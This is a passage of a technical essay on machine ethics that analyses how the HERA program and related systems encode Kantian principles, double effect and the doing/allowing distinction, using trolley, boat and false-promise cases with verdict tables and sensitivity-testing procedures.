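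The formula of universal law requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, such as "I will make a false promise in order to get money". The formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means", in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*. *Never Merely as a Means* points out that this doesn't prohibit using people as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver and a swindler uses his victim, so a program needs a definition of "merely" that distinguishes the two.

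A program can apply Kant's humanity and universal-law formulas without utilities. For the humanity formula, it needs a list of the people who count, the agent's goals, the causes of those goals, and a test for whether someone is treated merely as a means. For the universal-law formula, it needs the agent's maxim, a way to turn that maxim into a law for everyone, facts about how the world would change under that law, and a definition of the contradiction that makes a maxim fail.

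### The humanity formula in HERA

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, encoded the humanity formula for HERA. Their scenario model keeps HERA's actions, consequences and structural equations, drops the utilities and intentions, and adds four things:

- P lists the moral patients, the people who count morally in the case, including the agent.
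- K, the "affects" relation, records which actions and consequences affect which patients, and whether for better (+) or worse (−).
- G lists the goals of each action.
- B holds background variables for circumstances that the agent doesn't control.

An action treats a patient as an end if at least one of its goals affects the patient positively and none affects the patient negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means, both of which use "causes" in the sense of HERA's but-for test.

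- Reading 1: a causes some v that affects p, and v causes one of a's goals.
- Reading 2: a causes some v that affects p.

The effect on p can be good or bad, and v can be the action itself, because an action passes the but-for test as a cause of itself. The module permits an action if everyone the action treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

Reading 2 drops a condition from Reading 1, so at least as many people count as means under it, and it never permits an action that Reading 1 forbids. A table that shows otherwise contains an error or uses two different models. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closest to the ordinary meaning of using someone as a means, while Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of Kantian ethics. They leave the choice to the modeller. In their sample code, the class named after Kant's humanity principle loads Reading 1.

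### The switch case under both readings

In Lindner and Bentzen's switch model, each of the five survives if the agent pulls the lever, and the sixth person survives if the agent doesn't. The agent's goal in pulling the lever is for each of the five to survive, so the agent treats the five as ends.

Under Reading 1, the sixth person is not a means because his death, though it affects him, is a side effect and doesn't cause the rescue. Under Reading 2, he is a means simply because pulling the lever causes his death, and no goal benefits him. Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in a conference version of the paper with the same title, state that Reading 1 permits pulling and Reading 2 forbids it. Both permit refraining, so the permission sets are {pull, refrain} and {refrain}. A single theory's module can therefore give conflicting verdicts depending on the reading, even before the reader compares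 it with any other theory.

Reading 1 also gives a different verdict on the same events if the modeller moves one entry. The published model attaches the harm to the sixth person's failure to survive. Suppose the modeller instead records that pulling the lever affects him negatively, which is natural in English. Pulling the lever then both affects him and causes the rescue, so he is a means, and Reading 1 forbids it. The published models contain both kinds of entry, since the amputation and false-promise examples below attach a harm to the act itself. One workable rule is that an act affects someone only if it would do so even when none of its listed consequences followed. Under that rule, cutting off a leg affects the patient, but moving a lever doesn't affect the person on the track.

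The definitions also have a gap. They allow v to be an action or a consequence variable but not the negation of one, whereas the switch model represents the harm as "not survive". If the definitions are taken literally, nothing that is true after the pull affects the sixth person, so even Reading 2 permits the pull. Lindner and Bentzen clearly mean negations to count, since they test in their discussion whether the sixth person's not surviving causes the rescue. Replacing "survive" with a variable named "dies" avoids the problem.

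In the boat case, the throw doesn't cause the biggest man's death by the but-for test. So if the model records only his death as affecting him, both readings permit the throw, even the stricter Reading 2. If the model records that being thrown into the sea affects him, both readings forbid it.

The Kantian module does better than HERA's double effect module when the footbridge model has separate variables for the collision and the death. The double effect module then permits the push, but Reading 1 forbids it as long as the modeller records that the collision affects the man, because Reading 1 counts any event that affects him, whether for good or bad.

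### Lindner and Bentzen's other examples

Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia. Alice's happiness causes Celia's, which is Bob's only goal, so he treats Alice as a means and not as an end. The module forbids the gift although everyone affected benefits from it. If Alice's happiness is also one of Bob's goals, the module permits the gift. Lindner and Bentzen use the example to show how the Kantian principle differs from utilitarianism and double effect, which would permit the gift either way. But under Reading 1, the prohibition depends on a causal equation. If the sight of the gift pleases Celia directly, the same facts hold under each option, but Alice's happiness no longer causes Celia's. Reading 1 then permits the gift, while Reading 2 still forbids it.

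#### Suicide and amputation

Kant discussed both suicide and the amputation of a limb to save one's life. Lindner and Bentzen model each case as one act with one consequence, which is also the goal. The module forbids the suicide because death does not affect Bob positively, and permits the amputation because survival does. The verdicts therefore differ because of a single entry in the affects relation. In the story, though, Bob wants relief from pain. If the modeller makes relief the goal and records it as a benefit to Bob, the module permits the suicide. Lindner and Bentzen argue that Bob cannot benefit because he is destroyed, but this is a claim about death that has to be defended separately from the humanity formula.

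They also use the amputation to show that the Kantian principle can be more permissive than double effect, which they say never allows a harmful means. This is true of HERA's double effect module but not of the traditional doctrine, so the disagreement is an artifact of HERA's formula.

#### The false promise

In the false-promise case, Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends to keep it. His goal of keeping the money forever harms her, so she is a means but not an end, and both readings forbid the act. Kant gave the same verdict, but the model contains no promise and no false belief, so it could also describe a pickpocket's theft. The verdict also depends on how the modeller words the goal. Suppose Bob's goal is only to have the money, the model assigns the harm to a separate consequence, that Alice never gets it back, and the act of borrowing has no entry of its own. Alice's loss is then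 a side effect, and Reading 1 permits the false promise.

#### The drowning case and wasted talent

Alice is drowning, and Bob can rescue her or refrain. Both readings permit refraining, because Bob does not use Alice for anything when he refrains. Kant also held that people have a wide duty to further the ends of others as far as they can. To represent this duty, Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle", which requires choosing, from the permitted actions, one whose goals positively affect the most patients. Under this principle, Bob must rescue Alice.

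The addition makes the split in the switch case worse, because the two versions of the Kantian module now have no option in common. Under Reading 1, the added principle selects pulling, because the goals of pulling benefit five people and refraining has no goals. Under Reading 2, refraining is the only permitted option. The principle also counts the people who benefit but ignores how much each one gains. If Bob could either save Alice or hand sandwiches to two hungry hikers, it would select handing out the sandwiches.

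Lindner and Bentzen could not reproduce Kant's verdict on his example of wasted talent. Bob could become a great artist but prefers to enjoy himself. He uses nobody, and both options have a goal that benefits him, so the meritorious principle can't distinguish between them. The modeller could get Kant's verdict by adding people who would enjoy Bob's art. Lindner and Bentzen reject this because Kant presents developing one's talents as a duty to oneself, so the module would reach his verdict for the wrong reason.

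### Benefit and consent

HERA's Kantian module checks whether the agent's goals benefit the person being used, whereas many philosophers writing on Kant consider whether that person could share the agent's end or consent to the use. Papadaki (2016), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, discusses "end-sharing" and "possible consent" accounts. Samuel Kerstein formulated these accounts from the work of Allen Wood and Onora O'Neill in order to criticise the accounts, but Papadaki argues that his criticism fails.

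A test based on benefit can be more permissive than one based on consent. When the care robot lies to Mr. Smith to get him to exercise, he is a means, because his false belief affects him and leads to the robot's goal. But that goal is his own health, so he is also an end, and both readings permit the lie. On a consent account, the lie looks like a clear case of mere use, since nobody can agree to a deception that works only if they don't know about it. The module would also permit a surgeon to amputate the leg of a patient who refuses the operation, if the goal is the patient's survival.

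The benefit test can also be stricter than a consent account. A taxi driver agrees to the trip and gets paid, but the module forbids taking the taxi unless the driver's earnings are among the passenger's goals. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge this and take it to show how demanding the categorical imperative is. They add that someone who defends herself against a murderer must have his staying out of jail among her goals. A consent account would not normally require either goal. To apply one, the program would need a record of which uses each patient accepts or could accept, which the 2018 models don't contain. It would also need a rule for people who are unconscious or otherwise can't consent.

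Kant scholars don't agree on trolley cases either, so there is no settled set of answers to test the module against. Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, defends an account of mere use that distinguishes the switch case from the footbridge case. She argues, against the usual view, that a bystander who diverts the trolley in the loop case need not be using the one person merely as a means. Reading 1 also distinguishes the switch from the footbridge, but it forbids diverting the trolley in the loop, because the collision affects the one person and stops the trolley. *Kantian Trolleyology* examines the approaches of Kleingeld and five other philosophers and finds significant problems with each.

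According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, supporters of three kinds of deontology can claim Kant as their source. Agent-centred theorists can cite his focus on maxims, patient-centred theorists his ban on using people, and contractualists his requirement that everyone could will the same law. Reading 1 is closest to the patient-centred kind. The encyclopedia explains the switch case in much the same way, noting that the five would be saved whether or not the one person was on the other track.

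Lindner and Bentzen say that their aim is "not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant" but to show that their own interpretation can be useful in machine ethics. That aim is sensible for people building robots, but it limits what their module's verdicts mean. Under Reading 1, an F means that the agent achieves a goal through something that affects a person, and that the agent's goals either harm that person or don't benefit them. A P means only that nobody is in that position. Even if the module could perfectly detect when someone is treated merely as a means, a P would not show that Kant would approve of the action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Kant thought people could act wrongly without treating anyone merely as a means, for example by showing contempt. A label such as "humanity formula, Reading 1" therefore describes the row more accurately than "Kant".

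### Formalizations of the universal-law formula

Thomas Powers suggested in 2006 that a machine could test maxims using deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission), non-monotonic logic (in which new information can cancel a conclusion) or belief revision. Lindner and Bentzen note that Powers did not work out a formalization. Moshe Kroy had published a partial formalization in 1976, but without a computer program.

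Anyone who formalizes the formula has to decide what counts as a contradiction. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) describes three interpretations. On the logical interpretation, a maxim fails if the act becomes inconceivable when everyone follows the maxim. False promises fail this test because the practice of promising would disappear. Murder passes because people can kill each other without any social convention. On the teleological interpretation, a maxim fails if its universal adoption conflicts with purposes that rational agents have by nature, such as happiness. On the practical interpretation, which Christine Korsgaard championed, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted that way. Murdering a rival to get a job fails this test because the murderer could not keep the job securely if other applicants did the same. A universal-law module's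 verdict on murder can therefore change with the interpretation, as the humanity module's verdict on the switch does.

#### Singh's theorem prover

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) encodes the practical interpretation in Isabelle, a program that checks and searches for logical proofs. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. It is effective if the goal comes about exactly when the agent acts on the maxim. Singh's program marks a maxim as prohibited if it stops being effective when everyone adopts it.

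Singh's program proves that lying is prohibited, given the assumption that people stop believing a statement if everyone says it falsely. It permits joking, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. It also permits lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is, following Korsgaard's argument that the murderer is hiding his own intentions, so the maxim is one of lying to a liar. Singh notes in a code comment that the common-sense assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition and that the proof doesn't use them. The P for the lie to the murderer therefore reflects the absence of a prohibition, not a positive argument that the lie is acceptable.

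Singh tested three versions against eight properties that a Kantian system should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations and being able to prohibit the wrong kinds of promises and killings. The underlying logic alone passed none, Kroy's formalization passed two and Singh's passed all eight. But Singh checked the program against the tests while writing it, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than a score on new cases would be.

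#### Olson's logic of the will

Olson's formalization is a logic with written proofs. In it, an agent wills both that everyone follow the maxim and that she act on it herself. If these contradict each other, the act is impermissible. In the false-promise example, Karli wants travel money. The proof assumes that a promise gets her money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone in need of money makes false promises, nobody believes Karli, so she wills both that her promise works and that it doesn't.

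The verdict matches Kant's, but the assumption about belief is too strong because it implies that a single false promise destroys everyone's trust. Karli's own promise is enough, so a contradiction follows without supposing that anyone else adopts her maxim. Olson, citing Powers, acknowledges that the practice of promising survives occasional breaches and that representing this would require quantifiers such as "most" and "few". If the modeller leaves the assumption out, the contradiction disappears and the false promise becomes permissible.

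Olson criticises the 2018 formalization for resting on an informal and subjective notion of what affects people. Universal-law formalizations avoid that notion, but someone must choose the background facts and describe the maxim, and either choice can determine the verdict. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes the universal-law test because so few people share the name. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent such tailoring, but concedes that describing a murder as destroying a collection of cells might make it permissible.

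Olson's logic and HERA also treat wide duties differently. Olson's logic forbids the maxim of never helping anyone in order to have leisure, because Karli would not be alive to will anything in a world where nobody helps. Olson concludes that Karli must help somebody at some point. That leaves Bob free to ignore Alice while she drowns. Olson's rule turns his maxim of not helping Alice into the law that everyone who wants leisure leaves somebody unhelped, and under that law everyone could still get help from someone else. HERA's meritorious principle requires Bob to save her. Olson's logic also defines obligation by negating the act and keeping the purpose, so the duty it derives is to help for the sake of leisure, which no Kantian would give as the purpose of the duty.

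#### Generalization and autonomy

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, derive separate tests from the two formulas and say that their versions differ from Kant's. Their generalization principle requires that an agent can rationally believe that everyone could act as she does, for the same reasons, while those reasons still held for her. A shoplifter steals a watch because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone did this, shops would tighten security and she could not get away with it, so the theft fails the test. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner also fails if other drivers would start to ignore sirens once every ambulance driver did the same. Kim and colleagues leave such predictions to empirical research, so the background facts can be checked.

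Their autonomy principle, rooted in the humanity formula, forbids actions that the agent must believe to be incompatible with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. In their example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car that another car is following closely. Braking is permissible because a rear-end crash, even if likely, might not happen. Failing to brake is forbidden because the pedestrian could not avoid death or serious injury. Applied the same way to the switch case, the principle forbids both options, since pulling the lever defeats the plans of the one person and refraining defeats the plans of the five. Principles with Kantian roots have therefore produced three different permission sets for this case.

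#### Different verdicts from the two formulas

The next table compares HERA's humanity module with Olson's universal-law test. The universal-law column assumes that widespread lying makes people lose trust. In the siren case, the emergency is real. Lindner and Bentzen report the humanity verdicts on the switch, the false promise and the flowers, and Olson reports the universal-law verdict on the false promise. The other verdicts are hand calculations.

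| Act | Humanity, Reading 1 | Humanity, Reading 2 | Universal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | P | F | P |
| Push the man off the footbridge | F | F | P, unless heavy men would then avoid footbridges |
| Lie to Mr. Smith for his health | P | P | F |
| Borrow money on a false promise | F | F | F |
| Give Alice flowers to please Celia | F | F | P |
| Use an ambulance siren | F | F | P |
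| Kill an enemy out of hatred | F | F | P, unless someone also wants the killer dead |

Using the siren fails the humanity test because other drivers pull over, which helps the ambulance arrive but delays them, and the crew's goal doesn't benefit those drivers. It passes the universal-law test because sirens still work when every ambulance uses them in emergencies. Killing out of hatred fails the humanity test because the goal is to harm the victim. Under the universal-law test, the killing still achieves its purpose when everyone acts the same way, unless somebody would then kill the killer. Olson would probably assume that such a person exists, since he makes a similar assumption about rival job candidates because Karli can't be certain there are none.

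The lie to Mr. Smith matters most for HERA's published table, where the modules already had no permitted option in common. HERA's Kantian module would add a row that permits the lie, as the utilitarian row does, whereas a universal-law module would add a row that forbids the lie, which the utilitarian row requires.

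## Checking how doing and allowing are represented

HERA's Kantian module permits Bob to stand by while Alice drowns, because he doesn't use anyone by doing nothing. Under the double effect module, no harm counts against inaction either, because HERA's published models never represent refraining as a cause. Both results depend on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which comes from the scenario model's equations. The modeller writes these equations before any module runs. Results below without a named source are hand calculations from the published definitions.

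### What the distinction is and who accepts it

Pushing a swimmer's head under water is doing harm, and failing to throw a drowning swimmer a life preserver is allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, and their opponents almost universally disagree. The encyclopedia describes several accounts of where the line falls:

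- Foot looks at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Agents do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going. They allow harm if they remove a barrier to it or fail to stop it.
- Quinn looks at the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. If it is an action, the agent does harm, and if it is an inaction, the agent usually allows it. He makes an exception for a passenger who could stop a train but lets it run someone over in order to reach his destination. That passenger kills, because the train acts on his behalf.
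- Jonathan Bennett counts alternatives. Agents do harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would not have led to it.
- Fiona Woollard asks whether the agent's behaviour is part of the harmful sequence or only a condition for it. The answer can depend on ownership, because the absence of a barrier that belongs to the victim can count as part of the sequence. A review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), objects that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

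On all four accounts, a bystander who leaves the switch alone allows the five to die, but the accounts differ on more unusual cases. In one of Quinn's examples, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill unless Henry moves. On Bennett's account, Henry does harm by staying still, since almost any movement would save Bill, but Quinn thinks Henry only allows the death.

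Foot, Quinn and Woollard give the distinction moral weight because they think rights against interference are stronger than rights to aid. Quinn argues that if others could harm a man whenever they gained more than he lost, his body would not really be his. Woollard adds that people must also be permitted to allow some harms, because otherwise other people's needs could dictate what they do with their bodies and belongings. Bennett thinks the number of harmless alternatives has no moral importance in itself, so on his account the distinction has none either.

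Double effect is separate from the doctrine of doing and allowing because it concerns what the agent intends. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit his fortune intends the death but only allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* separates theories that emphasise intention from theories that emphasise causing. HERA's double effect module tests both what the agent intends and what the agent causes.

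### Two equations for the five deaths

In HERA's switch model, the five die exactly when the bystander does not throw the switch, which is written five := ¬throw. The model also has a variable for refraining, and every option makes exactly one of the two actions true, so a modeller could write five := refrain instead. Each option would still have the same outcome, and the utilitarian totals would remain 4 and −4.

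The double effect verdicts change because the but-for test turns off one action without turning on the other. Under five := refrain, turning off the throw leaves refraining off, so the five still survive. Throwing the switch therefore causes one death and no rescue, for a balance of −1. Turning off refraining makes the five survive, so refraining causes five deaths, for a balance of −5. The module forbids both options. The bystander's published intention also becomes inadmissible, because HERA requires an action to influence whatever the agent intends by it, and throwing the switch no longer influences whether the five survive.

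The modeller has the same choice for the one person's death, so there are four equivalent encodings of the case. The balance in the table is the total utility of everything the act causes.

| Equations | Who dies if neither action takes place | Balance: throw, refrain | Double effect: throw, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| one := throw; five := ¬throw | the five | 4, 0 | P, N/A |
| one := throw; five := refrain | nobody | −1, −5 | F, F |
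| one := ¬refrain; five := ¬throw | all six | 5, 1 | P, P |
| one := ¬refrain; five := refrain | the one | 0, −4 | N/A, F |

The utilitarian and Pareto verdicts are the same in every row, because those modules use only the facts under each option. (The P for refraining assumes that the modeller lists the one person's survival as its aim. The table uses N/A, as HERA does, for an act that causes nothing.)

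The choice of equation also affects the Kantian row. Under Reading 2, anyone affected by something the action causes counts as a means, and HERA's published Kantian model permits only refraining. If the modeller makes refraining a cause of the five deaths and records that those deaths harm the five, Reading 2 forbids refraining as well.

### HERA's verdicts on refraining

HERA's table marks refraining N/A under double effect, and the text gives conflicting explanations of why refraining is permissible. In the lying case, Lindner and colleagues say that it is permissible because it brings about no consequences. In the switch case, they say that the bad consequences of both options are side effects, which implies that refraining does have bad consequences. If the five deaths were a side effect of refraining, the module would have to weigh them against the survival of the one, and refraining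 would fail the positive-balance test with a balance of −4.

Read literally, the definition forbids refraining even if the missing good intention is ignored. It requires a balance of effects greater than zero, and an act that causes nothing has a balance of zero. A programmer can avoid this result by adding a rule that permits every option that causes nothing, but the P for refraining then comes from that rule rather than from the definition.

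That stipulation would also excuse the heir who lets the child drown. A defender of double effect would condemn his intention, but HERA's modeller cannot enter that intention because refraining influences nothing in the model. The heir's case therefore needs an equation that connects his inaction to the death, even though the switch model deliberately leaves such equations out.

The planning version of HERA's principles gives a different answer because its double effect balance covers the whole final state. Leaving the lever alone ends with one person alive and five dead, which scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the module forbids it. In the footbridge case, the module forbids both pushing the man and standing by. So two programs by overlapping teams give different verdicts on refraining under a principle with the same name.

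Frances Kamm's version of the switch case, with five people on each track, makes it easier to examine how a module treats refraining. The utilitarian module gives both options a total of 0 and permits both. Kamm thinks that the bystander must not turn the trolley, and she takes this to show that turning it and leaving it alone differ morally. With equations like the published ones, throwing the switch causes five deaths and five rescues. The balance is 0, so the double-effect module forbids throwing the switch, which matches Kamm's view if refraining counts as permitted. If the modeller instead makes each group's deaths an effect of the option that leads to them, the module forbids both options and no longer matches her view.

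### Do-no-harm and the Asimovian principle

Two principles from the planning version disagree about omissions because of how they are defined, not because of a modeller's equations. Lindner and colleagues define do-no-harm as ruling out harms that the agent could have avoided by leaving out some or all of the plan's actions, and the Asimovian principle as ruling out harms that some other available plan would have avoided.

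Do-no-harm always permits the empty plan, because that plan contains no actions to leave out. The principle forbids both pulling the lever in the switch case and pushing the man in the footbridge case, since the one person would live if the agent did nothing. The Asimovian principle permits no plan in either case, because the agent could avoid the one death by doing nothing and the five deaths by acting.

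The definitions differ only in the alternatives they compare a plan with. Do-no-harm compares it with plans that do less, whereas the Asimovian principle compares it with every plan. Suppose a child is drowning and a robot can rescue her without harming anyone. Do-no-harm permits the robot either to rescue her or to stand by, but the Asimovian principle permits only the rescue. Both principles are applied to the same model and use only the signs of the utilities, so this is a genuine disagreement about whether agents must prevent harm.

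Lindner and colleagues prove that do-no-harm permits every plan that the Asimovian principle permits. Removing actions from a plan produces another plan, so if no plan avoids a harm, no shortened version of the original does either. If a table has P in the Asimovian row and F in the do-no-harm row for the same plan, it must contain an error or its rows come from different models.

HERA's causal models do not keep this clean separation. Suppose a do-no-harm module in HERA forbids any act that is a but-for cause of a harm. For the four encodings in the table above, from top to bottom, it permits only refraining, neither option, both options, and only throwing. With five := refrain and one := throw, it gives the Asimovian verdict even though the principle is the same.

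Do-no-harm also favours passivity when a model includes more distant effects. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything people do may lead to unforeseeable harm in the far future, so a special objection to doing harm seems to require people to do as little as possible. One might object that unforeseeable benefits are just as likely, but Mogensen and MacAskill respond that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm (reported in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Charlotte Unruh disputes the original argument, replying that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when it increases somebody's risk in advance. A do-no-harm module has no such limit, because its models treat every listed effect as certain.

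A person's permission to allow harm may not extend to a robot. Kamm points out that reasons based on the victim's moral status can apply to machines, while reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not. On Woollard's account, permission to allow harm protects people's control over their own bodies and belongings. A care robot that owns nothing may have no claim to such control. If so, the ban on doing harm would still apply to it, but the case for permitting it to allow harm would be weaker.

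### How other programs represent inaction

The planning version represents refraining as an empty action with no effects, not as a variable. Timed events move the trolley whether or not the agent acts. The trolley reaches a track at the first time step and hits anyone on it at the second. Removing an action from a plan therefore shows what would have happened without it, and a modeller cannot make the five deaths an effect of refraining by choosing the wrong variable.

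*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) represents omissions explicitly. An omission occurs whenever an agent could perform an action and doesn't, so one moment of inaction can contain many omissions. An omission changes nothing in the world, but the program gives it causal effects opposite to those of the omitted action. Omitting to turn off a light, for example, causes it to stay on. In the switch case, omitting to throw the switch causes the track to stay set towards the five, which causes the collision and their deaths.

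Representing omissions explicitly could also help with the emergency brake case from the discussion of double effect, where HERA permits throwing the switch even though pulling the brake would save everyone. A bystander who throws the switch does not pull the brake, which would have stopped the trolley. This omission is therefore a cause of the one person's death, and a module could count it against the bystander.

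Sarmiento and colleagues object to programs that encode a death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, and also to programs that encode the five deaths as a direct effect of doing nothing. In their own language, facts persist unless an event changes them, and events such as a trolley's movement happen without an agent as soon as their conditions hold. A bystander who does nothing adds no event to the scenario, so the causal test has no act of refraining to assess.

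| Program | Representation of refraining | Does refraining cause the five deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| HERA | An action that no equation uses | No |
| Planning version | An empty action | No |
| Bonnemains and colleagues | A decision followed by the collision | Yes |
| Berreby and colleagues | An omission paired with an action | Yes |
| Sarmiento and colleagues | No event | No |

Berreby and colleagues' program labels actions and omissions separately, so a utilitarian module can treat them alike while another module gives omissions less weight. They say they do not mean to settle the philosophical debate about omissions. In HERA, the causal equations do not link the five deaths to the bystander's refraining, so a module cannot use them to count those deaths against the bystander.

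### Swapping the encodings

A reader who has a scenario model can test how much its verdicts depend on the treatment of inaction.

1. Find every equation that refers directly to an action.
2. Replace "the agent refrains" with "the agent performs none of the other actions", or the reverse, in one equation at a time and then in combination.
3. Check that every option still leads to the same facts. If the utilitarian or Pareto verdict changes, the new encoding is not equivalent.
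4. Run the other modules again, and don't rely on any verdict that changes until there is a reason to prefer one encoding.

In the boat case, the published equation makes the ship sink when the crew do not throw the man overboard. If the equation instead makes it sink when they refrain, switching off the throw leaves the ship afloat and the man alive. Throwing him then causes his death but no longer causes the rescue of the other three, so the balance falls from 3 to −1 and double effect forbids the throw. Double effect also forbids refraining, which causes all four deaths. The agreement between double effect and utilitarianism therefore fails the test.

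The ban on lying to Mr. Smith passes this test. If he acquires the false belief whenever the robot does not refrain, lying no longer causes the belief. The belief is still a but-for cause of his health, though, so it remains a harmful means and double effect still forbids the lie. Refraining changes from N/A to F because it now causes his ill health. A reader can therefore rely on the F for lying as far as this test goes, but not on any claim that double effect permits refraining.

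### Why one encoding may be the right one

The natural reply to the swap test is that the encodings were never equally good, because a structural equation also predicts what would happen under interventions, including in situations that aren't on the list of options. If the bystander faints before deciding, the trolley kills the five and spares the one. Only the published switch equations predict this. The other three encodings imply that everyone lives, that everyone dies, or that the trolley kills the person on the sidetrack.

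The same errors appear without a fainting bystander if we add an idle option, such as waving at the trolley. Under five := refrain, waving saves the five, because someone who waves is not performing the action called "refrain". Under one := ¬refrain, waving kills the one. Both predictions are absurd, so these encodings match the published one only when the list contains just two options. The P for throwing the switch therefore stands, since the verdict changes only when the modeller writes a false equation.

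The same procedure favours the published equations in the boat and lying cases. If the whole crew faints, the ship sinks, and if the robot breaks down, Mr. Smith forms no false belief.

This defence relies on comparing what an agent does with what would happen if the agent could not act at all. Alan Donagan proposed a similar test for distinguishing doing from allowing, and it has well-known counterexamples. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer who tortures someone to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same. The victim would have died even if the officer had done nothing, so such a test implies that he merely allowed the death.

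A programmer could instead compare each option with the other available option, so that not refraining would mean throwing the switch. Under all four encodings, throwing it would then cause one death and five rescues, while refraining would cause five deaths and spare the one. Double effect would therefore permit throwing and forbid refraining. But Shelly Kagan observes that the difference between doing and allowing disappears if one asks whether the harm would have occurred had the agent reacted differently. The verdicts become stable because the program now treats omissions as consequentialists do, and many defenders of double effect reject that view.

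People's sense of which equation is natural can also mislead them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports findings by Fiery Cushman and colleagues that moral appraisals affect whether people classify behaviour as doing or allowing. A modeller who already thinks that standing by is wrong may therefore find it natural to write refraining as a cause. In earlier experiments, the wording of a choice changed people's answers. Kamm argues in response that the correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except in cases of overdetermination. The fainting test applies that baseline, so two modellers with different moral views can still agree on its result.

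Even a correct equation doesn't show whether an agent does harm or allows it. In Foot's original case, a trolley driver must choose between killing one person and killing five. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander, who chooses between killing one and letting five die. If the driver or the bystander faints, the five die, so both cases have the same equation and HERA returns the same verdicts. Bennett describes someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by staying still. He does harm, but HERA's convention treats staying still as causing nothing.

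The reverse problem arises when an action allows harm. Jeff McMahan describes a donor who learns that his accountant is about to give away 10% of his income to save people in a poor village. The donor phones to stop the payment, and the people die. Most readers would say he let them die, but an equation that makes the deaths depend on the phone call represents the call in the same way as a shooting. In another of McMahan's cases, an enemy pulls away a firefighter's net while someone is falling towards it, which looks like killing. The equation has the same form in both cases. McMahan distinguishes them by who provided the protection, whether it needed further effort from that person, and whether it was already working, but HERA's models contain none of this information.

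A scenario model can therefore record the physical default correctly and still lack the information needed to distinguish doing from allowing under a given theory. The modeller can add who started the threat and who provided the protection, and can label omissions as Berreby and colleagues do. Each module can then apply its theory's rule for omissions, and a reader can check whether that rule accounts for the difference in verdicts.

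## Changing one feature at a time to find what drives each verdict

In HERA's published table, the Pareto module permits both options in the switch case but only the throw in the boat case. The cases differ in several ways, any of which could explain this. The boat case has four people instead of six, the crew use their hands instead of a switch, the boat model has an extra variable for the sinking ship, and the biggest man dies whatever the crew do. To find which difference matters, a reader needs a minimal pair, two cases that differ in exactly one feature.

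Kuhnert and colleagues attribute the difference to the doomed man. In the switch case, the people who die if the bystander acts and the people who die if he doesn't are separate groups. In the boat case, the man who dies if the crew act would also die if they didn't. Two minimal pairs built from the switch case test this explanation. (Results in this section without a named source are hand calculations from the published definitions.) With three people on the main track instead of five, the Pareto module still permits both options. If the modeller goes back to five and changes only the equation for the one person's death, so that he dies if the bystander throws the switch or if the five die, the module permits only throwing the switch, because refraining no longer saves anybody. The difference therefore comes from the victim being doomed, not from the number of people.

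Two cases that differ in only one feature of the model can differ in several ways in the story. Kuhnert and colleagues also describe a pregnant woman who will die if she is treated, while her triplets will die if she is not. The equations are the same as in the switch case, except that the number of people saved changes from five to three. But the woman is a patient, she is the mother of the people she would die for, and the doctors can ask her what she wants. A Kantian who cares about consent would find these differences more important than the number.

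### The procedure

1. Fix a base model and record each module's permission set.
2. Change one entry, such as an equation, a utility or an intention.
3. Note whether the new entry describes a different event or only writes the same event differently.
4. Run every module and record which verdicts flip.
5. Restore the base model before making the next change.
6. Try the changes in combination.

Even the modules that shouldn't respond to a change are worth running. If a utilitarian verdict flips when the modeller changes an intention, for example, the program has a bug or the modeller has accidentally changed something else.

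### The switch case, one change at a time

The base model is HERA's switch case with the information the Kantian module needs. Deaths and survivals have their published utilities, and the act has utility 0. The bystander's only aim besides the act itself is the survival of the five, which is also the goal in the Kantian part of the model. Each death harms the person who dies, and each survival benefits the survivor.

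The table gives the verdicts on throwing the switch. When the side track holds more people, each death and each survival among them counts for one point, as in the published model.

| Change to the base model | Utilitarian | Double effect | Kantian, Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | P | P |
| Two, three or four people on the side track | P | P | P |
| Five people on the side track | P (refraining too) | F | P |
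| Six people on the side track | F | F | P |
| The one death is what saves the five | P | F | F |
| The rescue of the five is what kills the one | P | P | P |
| The bystander also aims at the one death | P | F | F |
| The act itself has utility −1 | P | F | P |
| The act itself counts as harming the one person | P | P | F |

#### Numbers

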